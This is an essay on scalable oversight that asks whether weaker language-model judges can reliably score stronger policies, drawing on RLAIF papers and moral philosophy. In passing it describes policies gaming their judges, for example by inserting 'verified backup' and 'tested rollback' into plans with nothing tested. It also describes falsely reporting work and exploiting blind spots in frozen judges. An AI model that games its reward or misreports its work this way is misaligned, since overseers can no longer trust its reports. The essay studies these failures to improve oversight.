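# Can Language-Model Judges Still Evaluate AI Systems More Capable Than Themselves?

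## What a language-model judge does, and what it means for a policy to exceed it

A language-model judge is a language model that reads another AI system's output and returns a score, a preference between two outputs, or a verdict such as "pass" or "fail". Developers use judges to measure how good a system is. They also use them in training, where the judgments become rewards and the system is adjusted to earn more of them. This is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Researchers call the system being judged the policy, which is the reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the next action.

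Some tasks need no judge because a program can compare a sum with an answer key or run code against tests. No such program can tell whether a refusal was tactful or a summary fair, and human raters, who can, are slow and expensive. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) list open-ended research, summaries of long documents and trade-offs between values among the tasks that lack ground truth, meaning a correctness label that does not depend on the judge. They also think it natural for developers to use one generation of models to judge the next. A judge chosen this way is almost always weaker than the policy it evaluates. Using a weaker model as the supervisor is part of a wider research problem called scalable oversight, which the LessWrong topic page *Scalable Oversight* defines as reliable supervision of AI outputs even as the AIs become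 smarter than humans.

### How a verdict becomes a reward

The judge's prompt contains the task, the output, a standard to apply and instructions on the form of the answer. The standard may be a broad principle or a rubric, which is a list of specific criteria for the task. One prompt in *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) gives the judge a single criterion and the full record of an agent's actions (an agent is a system that carries out a task in steps, usually with software tools). The judge must answer "satisfied", "violated" or "not applicable", give a one-sentence reason, and identify the offending step by number and quote the offending action word for word. The quotation helps because a person can look it up much faster than they can reread the whole record.

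*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares three ways to extract a verdict from very small judges of 1.7 billion parameters. The judge can write its verdict out, researchers can read the probabilities it assigns to "Yes" and "No", or they can train a small classifier, called a probe, on its internal activations. A probability indicates how confident the judge is, which a written "Yes" does not. The paper compared the verdicts from all three methods with those of GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, so it measured how well a small judge reproduces a larger one's verdicts, not whether those verdicts were correct.

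Constitutional AI is the historical template for turning verdicts into training. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, wanted to train an assistant to refuse harmful requests and explain why, without using any human labels for harmfulness. They replaced the labels with sixteen written principles, the "constitution". An existing model, trained to be helpful but not harmless, answered prompts that people had designed to provoke harmful replies. It then criticised each answer against a randomly drawn principle and rewrote it. The researchers trained a new model on the rewritten answers.

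In the reinforcement learning stage that followed, the new model wrote two answers to each prompt. A separate model, the judge, received the conversation, one principle and the two answers marked A and B. One of the principles asked for the less harmful answer and told the judge to choose what a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would say. Bai and colleagues used the probabilities the judge gave to "A" and "B", scaled to add up to one, as the label instead of a written choice, so a 55 to 45 split counted as a weak preference. They combined 182,831 of these comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness and trained a preference model on both sets. The preference model gives each answer a score, which was used as the reward.

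When the judge in this pipeline reasoned step by step before answering, its probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and policies trained on those labels drifted towards extreme responses. Limiting every probability to between 40 and 60 percent fixed this.

Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than assistants trained with human labels for harm. Part of that advantage was due to a change in the instructions. The human labels came from an earlier period, when raters tended to reward evasive answers, whereas the crowdworkers in the final test were told to prefer a thoughtful refusal to an evasive one.

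Much current work scores answers against a rubric. In the notation of *RubricArmor* (2026), a rubric for the query *x* has *m* criteria, *c*₁ to *c*ₘ. The judge returns *v* = 1 if the response *y* meets a criterion and *v* = 0 if it does not, and the reward is the share of criteria met:

$$s(x,y) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} v(x,y,c_i)$$

A response that meets seven criteria out of ten earns 0.7. *Rubricon* (2026) used this kind of scoring to train Qwen3.5-9B, a model with nine billion parameters, on 1,204 prompts from the medical benchmark HealthBench. A second model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, scored every response against machine-written rubrics. The paper then tested the trained model on 500 held-out prompts with rubrics written by human experts. This is a useful safeguard, but Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite also scored the test responses, so any mistake it makes consistently would have raised both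 the reward and the test score.

Commercial developers seem to work in a similar way. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), the technical reports for Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 describe rubric-like criteria in training or data preparation, though the documentation is often partial.

### Barnett's argument and a reply

Language-model judges save money on human raters, which is an engineering convenience. The larger claim is that a judge can also specify things nobody knows how to write as code, including human values.

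Writers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, stressed for years how hard such a specification would be. Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the example of wishing that your mother, trapped in a burning building, would get further away from its centre. An explosion that throws her out would grant the wish. To fix the wish, you would have to add that she must survive, then that she must stay healthy, then many other things you care about but did not think to list.

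Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the Historical Value Misspecification Argument*, argued that language models had made this part of the problem much easier. He separated the task of writing down a function that tells good outcomes from bad ones from the task of getting an AI to care about that function, and made no claim about the second. On the first, he observed that GPT-4 gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and usually did what people meant by an instruction, even when that differed from the literal wording. He concluded that people could soon ask a successor whether an outcome was good or bad and use the answer as a "human value function". He stated that an adequate function should be about as good as humans. He also emphasized legibility, because a system may understand values and stay silent or lie about them, whereas a judge that answers on request gives people something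 they can inspect and use in other systems.

There was already some evidence for the premise. Bai and colleagues had tested whether models could pick the more helpful, honest and harmless response in each of 438 pairs. On the 221 older and easier pairs, models were right well over 90 percent of the time. Across the whole set, the trend with size suggested that models of more than 52 billion parameters would match preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. However, these were short conversations that the researchers had written and ranked themselves, and the text contained everything needed to judge the responses.

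Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting human approval. He thought the difficulty was getting the right thing into the AI's preferences rather than its predictions. His reply is about motivation and leaves Barnett's value function largely unchallenged.

Another exchange under the essay is more directly relevant to judges. A sympathetic reader summed up the argument as a very short program that calls GPT and asks it what's good. A critic answered that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers" is a short program too, and nobody thinks it solves any part of alignment. Barnett's defenders called this a bad analogy. They said the person on the phone fails because they are slower and less intelligent than the system asking for advice and have almost none of the context. A language model that is part of the system has none of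 these handicaps, they argued, because it shares the system's knowledge and train of thought.

I don't think we need to settle the dispute about alignment to see that the defence depends on the judge knowing what the policy knows. The usual judge in RLAIF is much closer to the person on the phone, because it is a separate model, often smaller than the policy and often frozen, meaning that it receives no updates while the policy trains against it.

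### The hospital example, and three meanings of "adequate"

Barnett imagined asking a model about outcomes. In training, the judge usually receives something produced before the outcome, such as a plan or a piece of code. Suppose a hospital asks an agent to move its prescription records from an old database to a new one. The agent can propose a gradual migration, in which both systems run side by side and the wards switch over one at a time, or a one-night migration, in which everything moves before the morning round. The judge must decide which proposal is better from the plans alone.

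The judge does not see the old database with its decades of odd entries, the night staff, or what happens the next morning. It may well have learned that gradual changes are generally safer, but two systems running in parallel can fall out of sync, and a nurse can read the outdated one. The open question is which plan leads to a wrong dose, since hardly anyone would dispute that a wrong dose is bad.

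The judge prompt in *When the Critic Falls Behind* deliberately imposes a similar limit by forbidding the judge to guess whether the agent's run succeeded. In that case the run is over and someone else can look up the result, but the hospital judge has no result to look up.

Tasks in 2026 already have this shape, though not always the same stakes. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026) describes training agents on whole tasks in simulated work environments, with several separate criteria for each task. Coding agents' records are so long that Kenton and colleagues list even summarizing one among the jobs that need better oversight.

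A judge can be adequate for such work in at least three senses, and evidence for one does not establish the others.

The most familiar meaning is that the judge gives correct verdicts on typical outputs. Researchers collect ordinary responses, get the correct verdicts from an answer key or careful people, and count how often the judge agrees. Barnett's standard of "about as good as humans" and the 438 pairs both concern this meaning. For the hospital, researchers would collect ordinary migration plans and check whether the judge prefers the same ones as database engineers do.

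A stricter meaning is that the judge gives correct verdicts on the outputs that training against it produces. Training pushes the policy towards whatever earns reward, including bad outputs that the judge accepts. Such a false positive may turn up once in a thousand ordinary responses, then become the normal response once the policy has found it. This is judge hacking, in which the policy gets better at winning approval but no better at the task. The hospital agent, for example, might learn that plans with the words "verified backup" and "tested rollback" score well, and include the words whether or not anyone has tested anything. Vojta Kovarik, in a comment on Barnett's essay, set a similar condition for values in general when he asked whether they would hold up under much more optimisation pressure.

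Constitutional AI produced a mild case of a reward that was sound on ordinary answers but went wrong on the answers it brought about. Bai and colleagues found that over-trained policies became too harsh, or attached stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their answers to hostile prompts. The judge may not have been at fault, because the policy was trained against a preference model that had also learned from human labels. Taking more votes from the same judge would not have helped much. Kenton and colleagues sample their judge eight times and average the votes, so six votes out of eight give a reward of 0.75. Averaging reduces random variation, but it does not remove an error that the judge makes every time.

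The most demanding meaning is that the judge's rankings match how actions turn out. A judge could agree with every engineer about every migration plan and still fail this test, because the engineers cannot know in advance what a plan will do either. Only the outcome can show whether a ranking was right, and it may come late or never. Rankings matter more than scores here because a common training method, group relative policy optimisation, credits each output by comparing it with other outputs for the same task. Under that method, scoring every plan too high by the same amount would do no harm, but ranking a worse plan above a better one would teach the policy to propose the worse plan.

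### Producing an answer and checking one

A policy that solves problems its judge cannot solve has not necessarily exceeded the judge's ability to check answers, because producing an answer and checking one are different abilities. Kenton and colleagues measured them separately. To measure producing, they gave their frozen judge the mathematics problems to solve, and it got 66.7 percent of the validation set right. The policy started slightly below that level and passed it early in training, which created a capability gap in producing answers. To measure checking, they compared the judge's verdicts on the policy's solutions with the answer key and computed the Matthews correlation coefficient, which equals 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth. The coefficient accounts for both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections, so a judge gets no credit for accepting everything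 when most answers are correct.

Checking an answer is often easier than finding it because, in many problems, the hard part is searching through the candidates. Few people could find the two prime numbers whose product is 8,633, but most can multiply 89 by 97 to check that answer. Similarly, a judge that could never have written a program can read its test results, and a judge that could not have found a proof may be able to follow it line by line. Developers can also design tasks to be easy to check. The criteria in *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* are concrete factual claims that the judge can check against the state of the simulated environment, so grading requires little judgment.

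The advantage shrinks when a flaw could be anywhere. The judge can reject a long program by finding one bad line, but to accept it with good reason, it must rule out bad lines everywhere. A critic, a second model that points out flaws, can help by telling the judge where to look. If the judge cannot recognise the flaw even when looking straight at it, it cannot check the answer at all, which is a much worse position than being unable to produce one.

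In the hospital case, checking a migration plan is harder than writing one, which is the reverse of the usual order. Almost any current model can write a respectable plan, so the judge may be as good as the policy at producing one. But the facts that decide between the two plans are in the hospital, not in the text. An agent that has spent hours in the old database may have found some of those facts, and the judge learns of them only if the plan mentions them.

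## Whether judging an action's value can be separated from judging the facts

Even if the judge cannot check what is happening in the hospital, developers could use it only to rate how good or bad a result is, with engineers, tests or the policy itself supplying the facts. A fairly weak model might do that well, just as a nurse who doesn't understand databases still knows that a late insulin dose is worse than a late lunch. Expected-value calculations, which multiply the probability of each outcome by its value, already assume that the two numbers can come from different people.

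Whether judging an action's value can be separated from judging the facts depends on what "separated" means. It could mean that description and evaluation are distinct in meaning, so that a descriptive sentence and an evaluative one could together replace any sentence that mixes the two. It could also mean that different assessors can do the two jobs, as when an engineer estimates how likely a failure is and a doctor decides how much it would matter. The strongest claim is that a mistake about the facts leaves the evaluation sound, and vice versa. People easily confuse these claims. Philosophers have used quite different arguments against the first two, and most of them were not thinking about computers.

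### Thick concepts

Moral philosophers call words such as "good", "wrong" and "ought" thin because they evaluate a thing but describe it very little. Thick words, such as "cruel", "tactful" and "selfish", do both. As Pekka Väyrynen explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, calling an act selfish normally marks it as bad, but a bad act only counts as selfish if the agent gave her own interests some priority over other people's. Bernard Williams introduced the term "thick concept" in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). In a passage that Scanlon quotes, Williams observed that the world guides how people apply such concepts, because they can apply "coward" rightly or wrongly and agree about a new case. He added that when such a concept applies, it often gives someone a reason to act.

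Judges' instructions contain many thick words, which describe as well as evaluate. In the Constitutional AI principle about a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person, "wise", "polite" and "friendly" are at least fairly thick, and only "ethical" is thin.

R. M. Hare and Simon Blackburn hold that a thick concept has two parts, a description and an attitude towards whatever fits it. On this view, someone who calls a remark rude describes it as causing offence by showing a lack of respect, and also expresses disapproval. Blackburn has a moral reason for wanting the parts to be separable. He claims that people who call adult women "cute" are reacting with admiration or envy to an infantile, unthreatening appearance. He thinks that to criticise them, we need to be able to point to the appearance and deny that it deserves admiration, which we could not do if the word's description and attitude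 were inseparable.

Philippa Foot argued in 1958 that description and condemnation are closely linked. Anyone who grants that a remark causes offence by showing a lack of respect, she claimed, cannot consistently deny that it is rude, and to call it rude is to condemn it. If she were right, a complete enough factual report would settle the verdict and leave an evaluator with nothing to do. The usual reply applies her reasoning to "lewd", a word that many people reject. By that reasoning, anyone who grants that an act is an overt sexual display must call it lewd and so condemn it, yet many people would grant the description and see nothing to condemn. Väyrynen's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether this defeats Foot, because an act might be lewd even if people refuse to call it that, just as a dried plum is a prune whatever they call it. The objection does show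 that two people can agree on everything that happened and still disagree about condemning it, which is the kind of disagreement an evaluator is there to settle.

### The disentangling argument

John McDowell attacked the two-part picture itself in "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981). He supposed, for the sake of argument, that an evaluative concept such as "cruel" does split into an attitude and a plain description that covers exactly the same cases. Väyrynen reconstructs the rest of the argument as follows.

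1. If the concept splits like this, somebody could learn the description alone and pick out everything that competent speakers call cruel, including new cases, without understanding why those speakers mind cruelty.
2. Nobody could do this. To know how speakers will go on using the word, you have to understand the evaluative outlook behind it.
3. So the concept does not split like this.

The argument depends almost entirely on the second premise. McDowell supports it by imagining an outsider to a close-knit moral community. For example, the outsider might be unable to enter, even in imagination, into the sexual morality that gives "lewd" its point. Many philosophers find it implausible that this person, after seeing hundreds of acts that the community calls lewd and hundreds that it does not, would classify the next one correctly.

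Hilary Putnam made a related case in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy*. A review in the Mises Review quotes his claim that nobody can state the descriptive meaning of "cruel" without using the word or a synonym. First Things' *Fact/Value Dichotomy* gives another of his examples. Someone who sees a man beating a child senseless does not see the cruelty as a separate thing, but "cruel" is not a theoretical term either, because using it does not commit anyone to the idea that all cruel people share some brain state. According to *The Last Collapse?* (2022), a critical essay on the book, Putnam objected specifically to the way the positivists inflated a distinction between descriptive and evaluative sentences into a dichotomy.

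A stronger thesis, which philosophers call shapelessness, lies behind McDowell's second premise. It holds that the things people call cruel have nothing in common that can be described in purely factual terms. "Water" does not mean "H2O", but chemists found that both refer to the same substance. If shapelessness is true, scientists will never make a similar discovery about cruelty, so the problem goes beyond how the word is defined.

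Whether rubrics work depends partly on this dispute. Someone who replaces "Was the reply tactful?" with five checkable criteria assumes that the criteria pick out the tactful replies. McDowell's argument gives a reason to expect that assumption to hold for the kinds of reply the rubric writer had in mind and to fail for unfamiliar ones, which training against a judge tends to produce. Asking the judge directly whether the reply was tactful avoids the list, but then the judge has to apply the word as someone who understands its evaluative point would.

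A language model may not be an outsider in McDowell's sense, because it has learned from so much of insiders' writing. If it applies "cruel" correctly to new cases, McDowell's side can say that it has absorbed the insiders' outlook, and Hare's side can say that it has found a descriptive pattern that philosophers could never put into words. We can't tell from its answers alone which side is right. Someone choosing a judge can leave that question open and ask whether the model will still apply the word correctly to the outputs that training will produce.

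### What defenders of separability can give up

The argument works only against someone who thinks that every thick word has a purely descriptive equivalent that applies to exactly the same things. Several defenders of separability have dropped that assumption and still divide a thick word's meaning into a descriptive part and an evaluative part.

Stephan Burton takes "selfish" to mean, roughly, bad in a certain way because of some particular instance of putting oneself first. But the description "putting oneself first" also covers many acts that aren't selfish. Which ones are selfish depends on context, so an outsider who knew only the description would get many cases wrong, as McDowell predicts.

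Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka build evaluation more deeply into the concept of courage. On their account, an act is courageous if it is good because the agent accepts harm, or the risk of it, for the sake of goods greater than that harm. The word "goods" is evaluative, so you cannot say even what general type of act courage is without a view about which aims are worth having. They still consider description and evaluation separable, because each part of the definition is either a description or a thin evaluation.

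Brent Kyle treats thick concepts as expanded versions of thin ones, just as "Chuck is ready" can mean that he is ready to party or ready for work. On this view, "kind" means something like "good to someone as an end."

All of these analyses have unresolved problems. Burton needs an account of what picks out the relevant instances, and if that account has to use the word "selfish", his analysis is circular. Kyle roughly defines "courageous" as being true to a good cause despite risk, but that also fits many reckless acts.

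Still, they show that McDowell's argument does not refute the claim about meaning. A concept can have an evaluative part and a descriptive part even if no description picks out exactly the same cases as the whole concept. This result is weaker than a developer would want, because the evaluative part helps determine which cases the word covers. Someone who asks a factual assessor "Was this reckless?" is asking for a value judgment, even though the question looks factual. "Did the agent test the rollback on records from before 2005?" is much closer to a question of fact.

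### Inductive risk

Even if developers ban thick words from the factual report, values can still influence it, because someone has to decide when a statement is well enough supported to include.

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, gave the classic version of this argument. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses, and because evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, accepting one means deciding that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would demand much more evidence that a drug contains no lethal quantity of a toxin than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Rudner pointed out that conventional levels of statistical significance also set an acceptable risk of error. His claim was about what accepting a hypothesis involves, and he left it to psychologists and sociologists to find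 out whether scientists notice themselves making these judgments. Philosophers now call the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk, a term Carl Hempel introduced.

By the same reasoning, reporting that "the backup is complete" involves deciding how much checking is enough. Prescription records need more checking than photographs of the hospital's summer party.

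Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, accepted Rudner's reasoning that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgment. He concluded that scientists should stop accepting hypotheses and instead report probabilities, letting other people decide what to do. His example was a batch of polio vaccine. The hypothesis that it contains no active virus does not mention what anyone will use it for. A physician about to inoculate children needs to be surer than a vet about to inoculate pet monkeys, so no single decision to accept or reject the hypothesis can serve them both. Adopting the strictest standard would be wrong for everyone whose decision called for a less strict one. The physician and the vet can, however, use the same probability.

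The standard rule for rational choice shows why. Suppose that acting on a hypothesis does an amount of good *G* if the hypothesis is true and an amount of harm *L* if it is false, and that doing nothing is worth zero. If *p* is the probability that the hypothesis is true, acting is the better choice when *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, which rearranges to

$$p > \frac{L}{L+G}$$

Jeffrey applied the rule to skating on Lake Carnegie. Someone who thinks the ice is four times as likely to hold as to break has *p* = 0.8. If an afternoon's skating is as good as a soaking is bad, the threshold is 0.5, so they should skate. In the hospital case, suppose the engineers estimate a 0.95 probability that the one-night migration works. A hospital that thinks a failure is 99 times as bad as a success is good has a threshold of 0.99 and should refuse. A small clinic with paper copies of everything might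 think a failure is only four times as bad, which gives a threshold of 0.8, so it should go ahead. The engineers can report the same probability without knowing which of the two will read it.

Language-model judges seem well suited to Jeffrey's scheme because researchers can read the probability that a judge gives to "Yes". But that probability is useful only if it is accurate, and developers do not always treat it as a degree of belief. "Constitutional AI" moved its judge's probabilities towards 50% to stabilise training, and a vet or physician could not have used the adjusted probabilities.

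Rudner had anticipated the reply that scientists need only report probabilities. He wrote that anyone who reports a probability of 0.95 has accepted the hypothesis that it is 0.95, so the value judgment has only moved to that step. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities any more than other hypotheses, but he counted the objection among the weightiest difficulties for his view. He also acknowledged that his view presupposes a satisfactory theory of probability, would be very hard to put into practice, and does not resemble science as we know it, since textbooks list Maxwell's equations without attaching a degree of confirmation.

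I worry less about the regress than I would about Jeffrey's other problems if he were advising the hospital. An error of a point or two in *p* changes nothing for the clinic but could matter a good deal for the hospital, whose threshold is 0.99.

Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed, and rebuilds it around the form in which advisers have to report their results. Training restricts that form more than governments do, because the reward for the model being trained has to be a single number, and somebody must decide how to turn a set of probabilities into that number.

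### Values in the evidence itself

Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argues that scientists take inductive risks before they reach a conclusion, when they choose a method, classify their data and pick the assumptions for interpreting them. Reporting probabilities does not solve this problem, and the people who read the probabilities never learn about most of these choices.

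Her main example is a 1978 study of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, by Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical. They dosed rats for two years and mounted slices of the animals' livers on slides, and regulators relied heavily on the results. Pathologists have read the slides from the female rats at least three times. Kociba's team read them first, Robert Squire reread them in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and seven pathologists did so again in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. The tumour counts differed entirely because of how people classified the same slides. The 1990 group used a new system meant to make classification clearer, but they still had to settle some slides by majority vote.

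A pathologist who calls every borderline slide harmless will miss some cancers, make dioxin look safer than it is and encourage weak regulation, while one who calls them all malignant will encourage regulation that costs industry more than it should. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would normally help, because they could not then tell which way an error would push the result. It could not fully work here because livers from the two higher-dose groups showed visible signs of poisoning, and most of the borderline slides came from those groups.

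Scientists also had to choose how to interpret the results. Some assumed that dioxin causes no cancer below a certain dose, and others assumed that the risk shrinks with the dose but never disappears. The study could not show which assumption was right, because with only 50 female rats at each dose, it could not have detected a one percent rise in cancer. Countries that assumed a safe dose set their dioxin limits about 100 times higher than countries, such as the United States, that did not.

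Douglas argues that values should influence which errors we risk but should never count as evidence, so wanting dioxin to be harmless is no reason to believe that it is. She gives values little or no role when the uncertainty is tiny or when a mistake would have no effect outside the research field.

An agent's record of its work also contains borderline cases. Suppose the migration agent's trial run produced 400 warnings, and a model summarises them for the judge as "minor formatting issues". Some may be dates in an unusual format, and others may be dosage units that the new system reads differently. The summary already reflects a choice about which mistakes to risk. Jeffrey's approach can handle part of this problem if the summary gives the count under both a strict and a lenient reading, but somebody still has to choose those two readings.

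Despite these arguments, one assessor can establish the facts and another can judge the action's value, provided two conditions are met. Pathologists and regulators divide the work this way, and regulators would be much worse than pathologists at reading slides. But the assessor who establishes the facts has to know which errors would be serious, and the one who evaluates them has to be able to find out how the first decided the doubtful cases. If a judge receives only a finished description, neither condition is met.

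### One verdict, taken apart

Suppose the judge gives this verdict on the second proposal: "The one-night migration is reckless. The agent tested the rollback only on records from the past five years. There is a serious chance that older prescriptions will not load, and saving two weeks of double entry is not worth a wrong dose."

| Part of the verdict | Kind | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
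| The agent tested the rollback only on recent records | Factual | The agent's log |
| Older prescriptions will not load | Factual | A trial run on a copy of the old database |
| Two weeks of double entry is a smaller cost than a wrong dose | Evaluative | Weighing the harm to a patient against the staff's time |
| The chance is "serious" | Resists sorting | A probability, and a view on how high is too high when patients could come to harm |
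| The plan is "reckless" | Resists sorting | What the agent knew, what else it could have done, and whether the benefit justified the risk |

Rewriting helps with the last two rows. If the judge replaces "a serious chance" with "a 3 percent chance", the phrase becomes factual, and the judge can say separately how high a chance is too high. "Reckless" is harder to separate. Even after the judge has stated the facts about knowledge and alternatives, it still has to decide whether the benefit justified the risk. The evaluative row also depends on facts. A wrong dose might be a paracetamol tablet given an hour late or ten times the intended morphine, and nobody can properly judge how bad the error is without knowing which.

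Other words that judges need for complex actions depend on different facts, as "deceptive" does on intent. If an agent writes "verified backup" in a plan when nobody verified the backup, the statement is false, but the agent may have written it because it misread its own log or because earlier judges rewarded the phrase. Whether the second case counts as deception depends partly on what we want to condemn as deceptive, and reading more of the log would not settle that.

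Whether something was done "with informed consent" depends on what people understood. An interview could establish whether the ward managers signed off on the plan without realising that the records could be unavailable until noon. How much they needed to understand for their consent to count is an evaluative question, because it depends on which risks are important enough that they should have heard about them.

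Whether a plan is proportionate depends on the alternatives. With only two plans to compare, the judge may reasonably find the one-night migration proportionate if the gradual one is much worse. If an engineer then points out that the hospital could move the current inpatients first and everyone else later, the verdict should change, although nobody's values have changed and nothing in the original plan was wrong.

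### Do errors stay on their own side?

The case of the third plan shows that a judge with excellent values will still reach the wrong verdict if it doesn't know about a better alternative. Poor values can also lead to factual errors, since a summariser who cares too little about dosage units will classify warnings about them as formatting issues and produce a misleading factual report. So the strongest claim, that a mistake in one job leaves the other unaffected, is false as it stands.

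A narrower version of the claim is more defensible. The judgment "if nobody tested the rollback on old records, this plan is reckless" can be right even when somebody did test it. A judge that gives its verdicts in this conditional form can be wrong about what happened at the hospital and still be right about what counts as reckless, and people can correct the condition without replacing the judge. This works only if the judge's evaluation responds to the facts in the description, which experiments can test.

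A division between judging value and judging facts might show up inside the model. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) located the attention heads (components that move information between words) that 14 models relied on for moral judgment, then tested those heads on moral, normative and descriptive pairs of sentences. With a plain question, the models preferred the better version in 97 to 100 percent of pairs. Removing the heads reduced the gap between the two versions by 30 percent on moral pairs, 35 percent on normative pairs and 30 percent on descriptive pairs, while removing randomly chosen heads reduced it by 3 to 4 percent. The models therefore do not seem to use these heads only for moral questions. This is weak evidence that judging value and judging facts are entangled, because the heads may do something general, such as comparing two sentences,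 and because on descriptive pairs removing them had a larger effect than removing any random set in only 8 of the 14 models.

Testing the verdicts themselves is more direct. A good judge should give the same verdict when an irrelevant detail changes. To check this, *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) includes a prompt for writing a version of an ethical dilemma with exactly one morally irrelevant detail changed, such as the weather or the time of day, and no changes to relationships, intentions or outcomes. Following the prompt requires first deciding which details could affect the moral judgment. Even a test of whether a model responds to the right facts therefore depends on a value judgment about which facts matter, though hardly anyone will dispute that the weather is irrelevant.

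A good judge should also change its verdict when a relevant fact changes. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) took 30 moral scenarios from earlier psychological studies and made small wording changes that altered their meaning. In one, a person cut off a village elder's beard "to shave him" instead of "to shame him". The researchers then compared people's ratings with those from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model.

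One scenario described a person who always pays off their debts before buying things for themselves. People rated it 2.56 on average, and GPT-4o-mini rated it 3.7. In the reworded version, the person pays off their debts before buying food for their children. The human average fell to −0.32, with wide disagreement, while GPT-4o-mini rated it 3.81, with almost no variation.

This result comes from one scenario and a small model that is now well behind the best, so it is weak evidence about how often current judges make the same mistake. But it does show a kind of failure that a division of labour would not fix. The sentence included the fact about the children, and the model probably would have said that feeding one's children matters if someone had asked. If a judge scores the hospital's plans this way, engineers could find every fact about the old database and add it to the description,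 and the score would barely move.

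## Splitting evaluation into predicting consequences and scoring outcomes

GPT-4o-mini had the fact about the children in front of it and gave it no weight. The hospital's judge has the opposite problem. It would probably weigh the state of the old database sensibly if somebody could tell it what that state was. Decision theorists write these two abilities as two terms in one formula, in which an action's value is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is:

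$$V(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\,U(o)$$

Here *a* is an action, such as carrying out one of the migration plans, and *o* is a possible outcome. Exactly one of the possible outcomes must occur, so their probabilities add up to one. *P*(*o* | *a*) is the probability that *o* happens if the hospital does *a*, *U*(*o*) is a number for how good or bad *o* is, and Σ means summing the products over all outcomes. Estimating *P* is consequence prediction, and assigning *U* is outcome scoring. Because *U* depends only on the outcome, a nurse could supply it without reading either plan.

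*P*(*o* | *a*) has to describe what the action would cause, which can differ from what usually happened when people took it. If only hospitals with tidy databases have tried one-night migrations, nearly all the recorded migrations went well. A judge that learned from those records would overestimate how well a one-night migration would go at a hospital whose database has decades of odd entries.

### The two plans in numbers

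Suppose the gradual plan has a 90 percent chance of working and scores 10 points if it does. If it fails, the two systems fall out of sync and staff spend weeks reconciling them, which scores −20. The plan's expected score is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. The one-night plan scores 12 if it works, because the wards get the new system sooner, and −400 if it fails and patients get wrong doses. The judge estimates a 0.5 percent chance that the one-night plan will fail, but the true figure is 3 percent.

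| Plan | Probability of failure | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual | 10% | 7 |
| One-night, by the judge's estimate | 0.5% | 9.94 |
| One-night, where the plans tie | about 1.2% | 7 |
| One-night, in truth | 3% | −0.36 |

The judge picks the one-night plan, although the gradual one is better by more than 7 points. If *q* is the probability that the one-night plan fails, its value is 12 − 412*q*, which equals 7 when *q* is 5/412, or about 1.2 percent. The outcome values stayed the same, so a doctor who audited the judge's scores for a messy ward and a wrong dose would agree with both and miss the mistake.

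The formula multiplies probabilities by values, so underestimating the chance of a wrong dose sixfold distorts the score as much as underestimating its harm sixfold. Underestimating the harm is easier to catch because many people in a hospital have views on how bad a wrong dose is. Small probabilities are hard to check. To rule out a failure rate above 1.2 percent with 95 percent confidence, the hospital would need records of about 250 similar migrations, all of them successful. Forecasting errors also matter much less for the gradual plan, whose value changes by 0.3 for each percentage point of error, than for the one-night plan, whose value changes by 4.12. A weak predictor is therefore most dangerous when the plan nearly always works but occasionally fails disastrously.

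### Proposals built on the split

The economist Robin Hanson designed a form of government around this division. In *Futarchy*, he proposes that elected representatives define a measure of national welfare and apply it after the fact, while speculators bet on which policies would raise it. A proposal becomes law when the market clearly estimates that it would increase expected welfare. The market compares welfare if the policy passes with welfare if it does not. It can do this with called-off bets, which return everyone's stake if the condition never comes true. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Hanson described democracy as a system for aggregating both values and information. He wants to replace only the part that handles information, hence his slogan, "vote on values, but bet on beliefs".

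Hanson trusts markets to estimate *P* because people who know little either stay out or lose their money. His examples include racetrack odds that beat the experts, orange juice futures that improved on government weather forecasts, and betting markets that beat Hewlett Packard's own forecasts of its printer sales. All of these bets settle fairly quickly on a result nobody disputes. Bets on national welfare are harder to settle, and Hanson (2013), in *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?*, works through thirty-three design issues of this and other kinds. His market prices also have the same problem as the hospitals' records. If governments pass a policy mainly in good years, welfare will look high when the policy passes, whether or not the policy helps.

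*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a mathematical version of this division, strong enough to support proofs. A world model predicts how an AI system's outputs affect its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then checks that the system satisfies the specification according to the world model. The paper argues that without a world model, people can verify only how a system's inputs relate to its outputs, although they usually care about how its inputs relate to outcomes.

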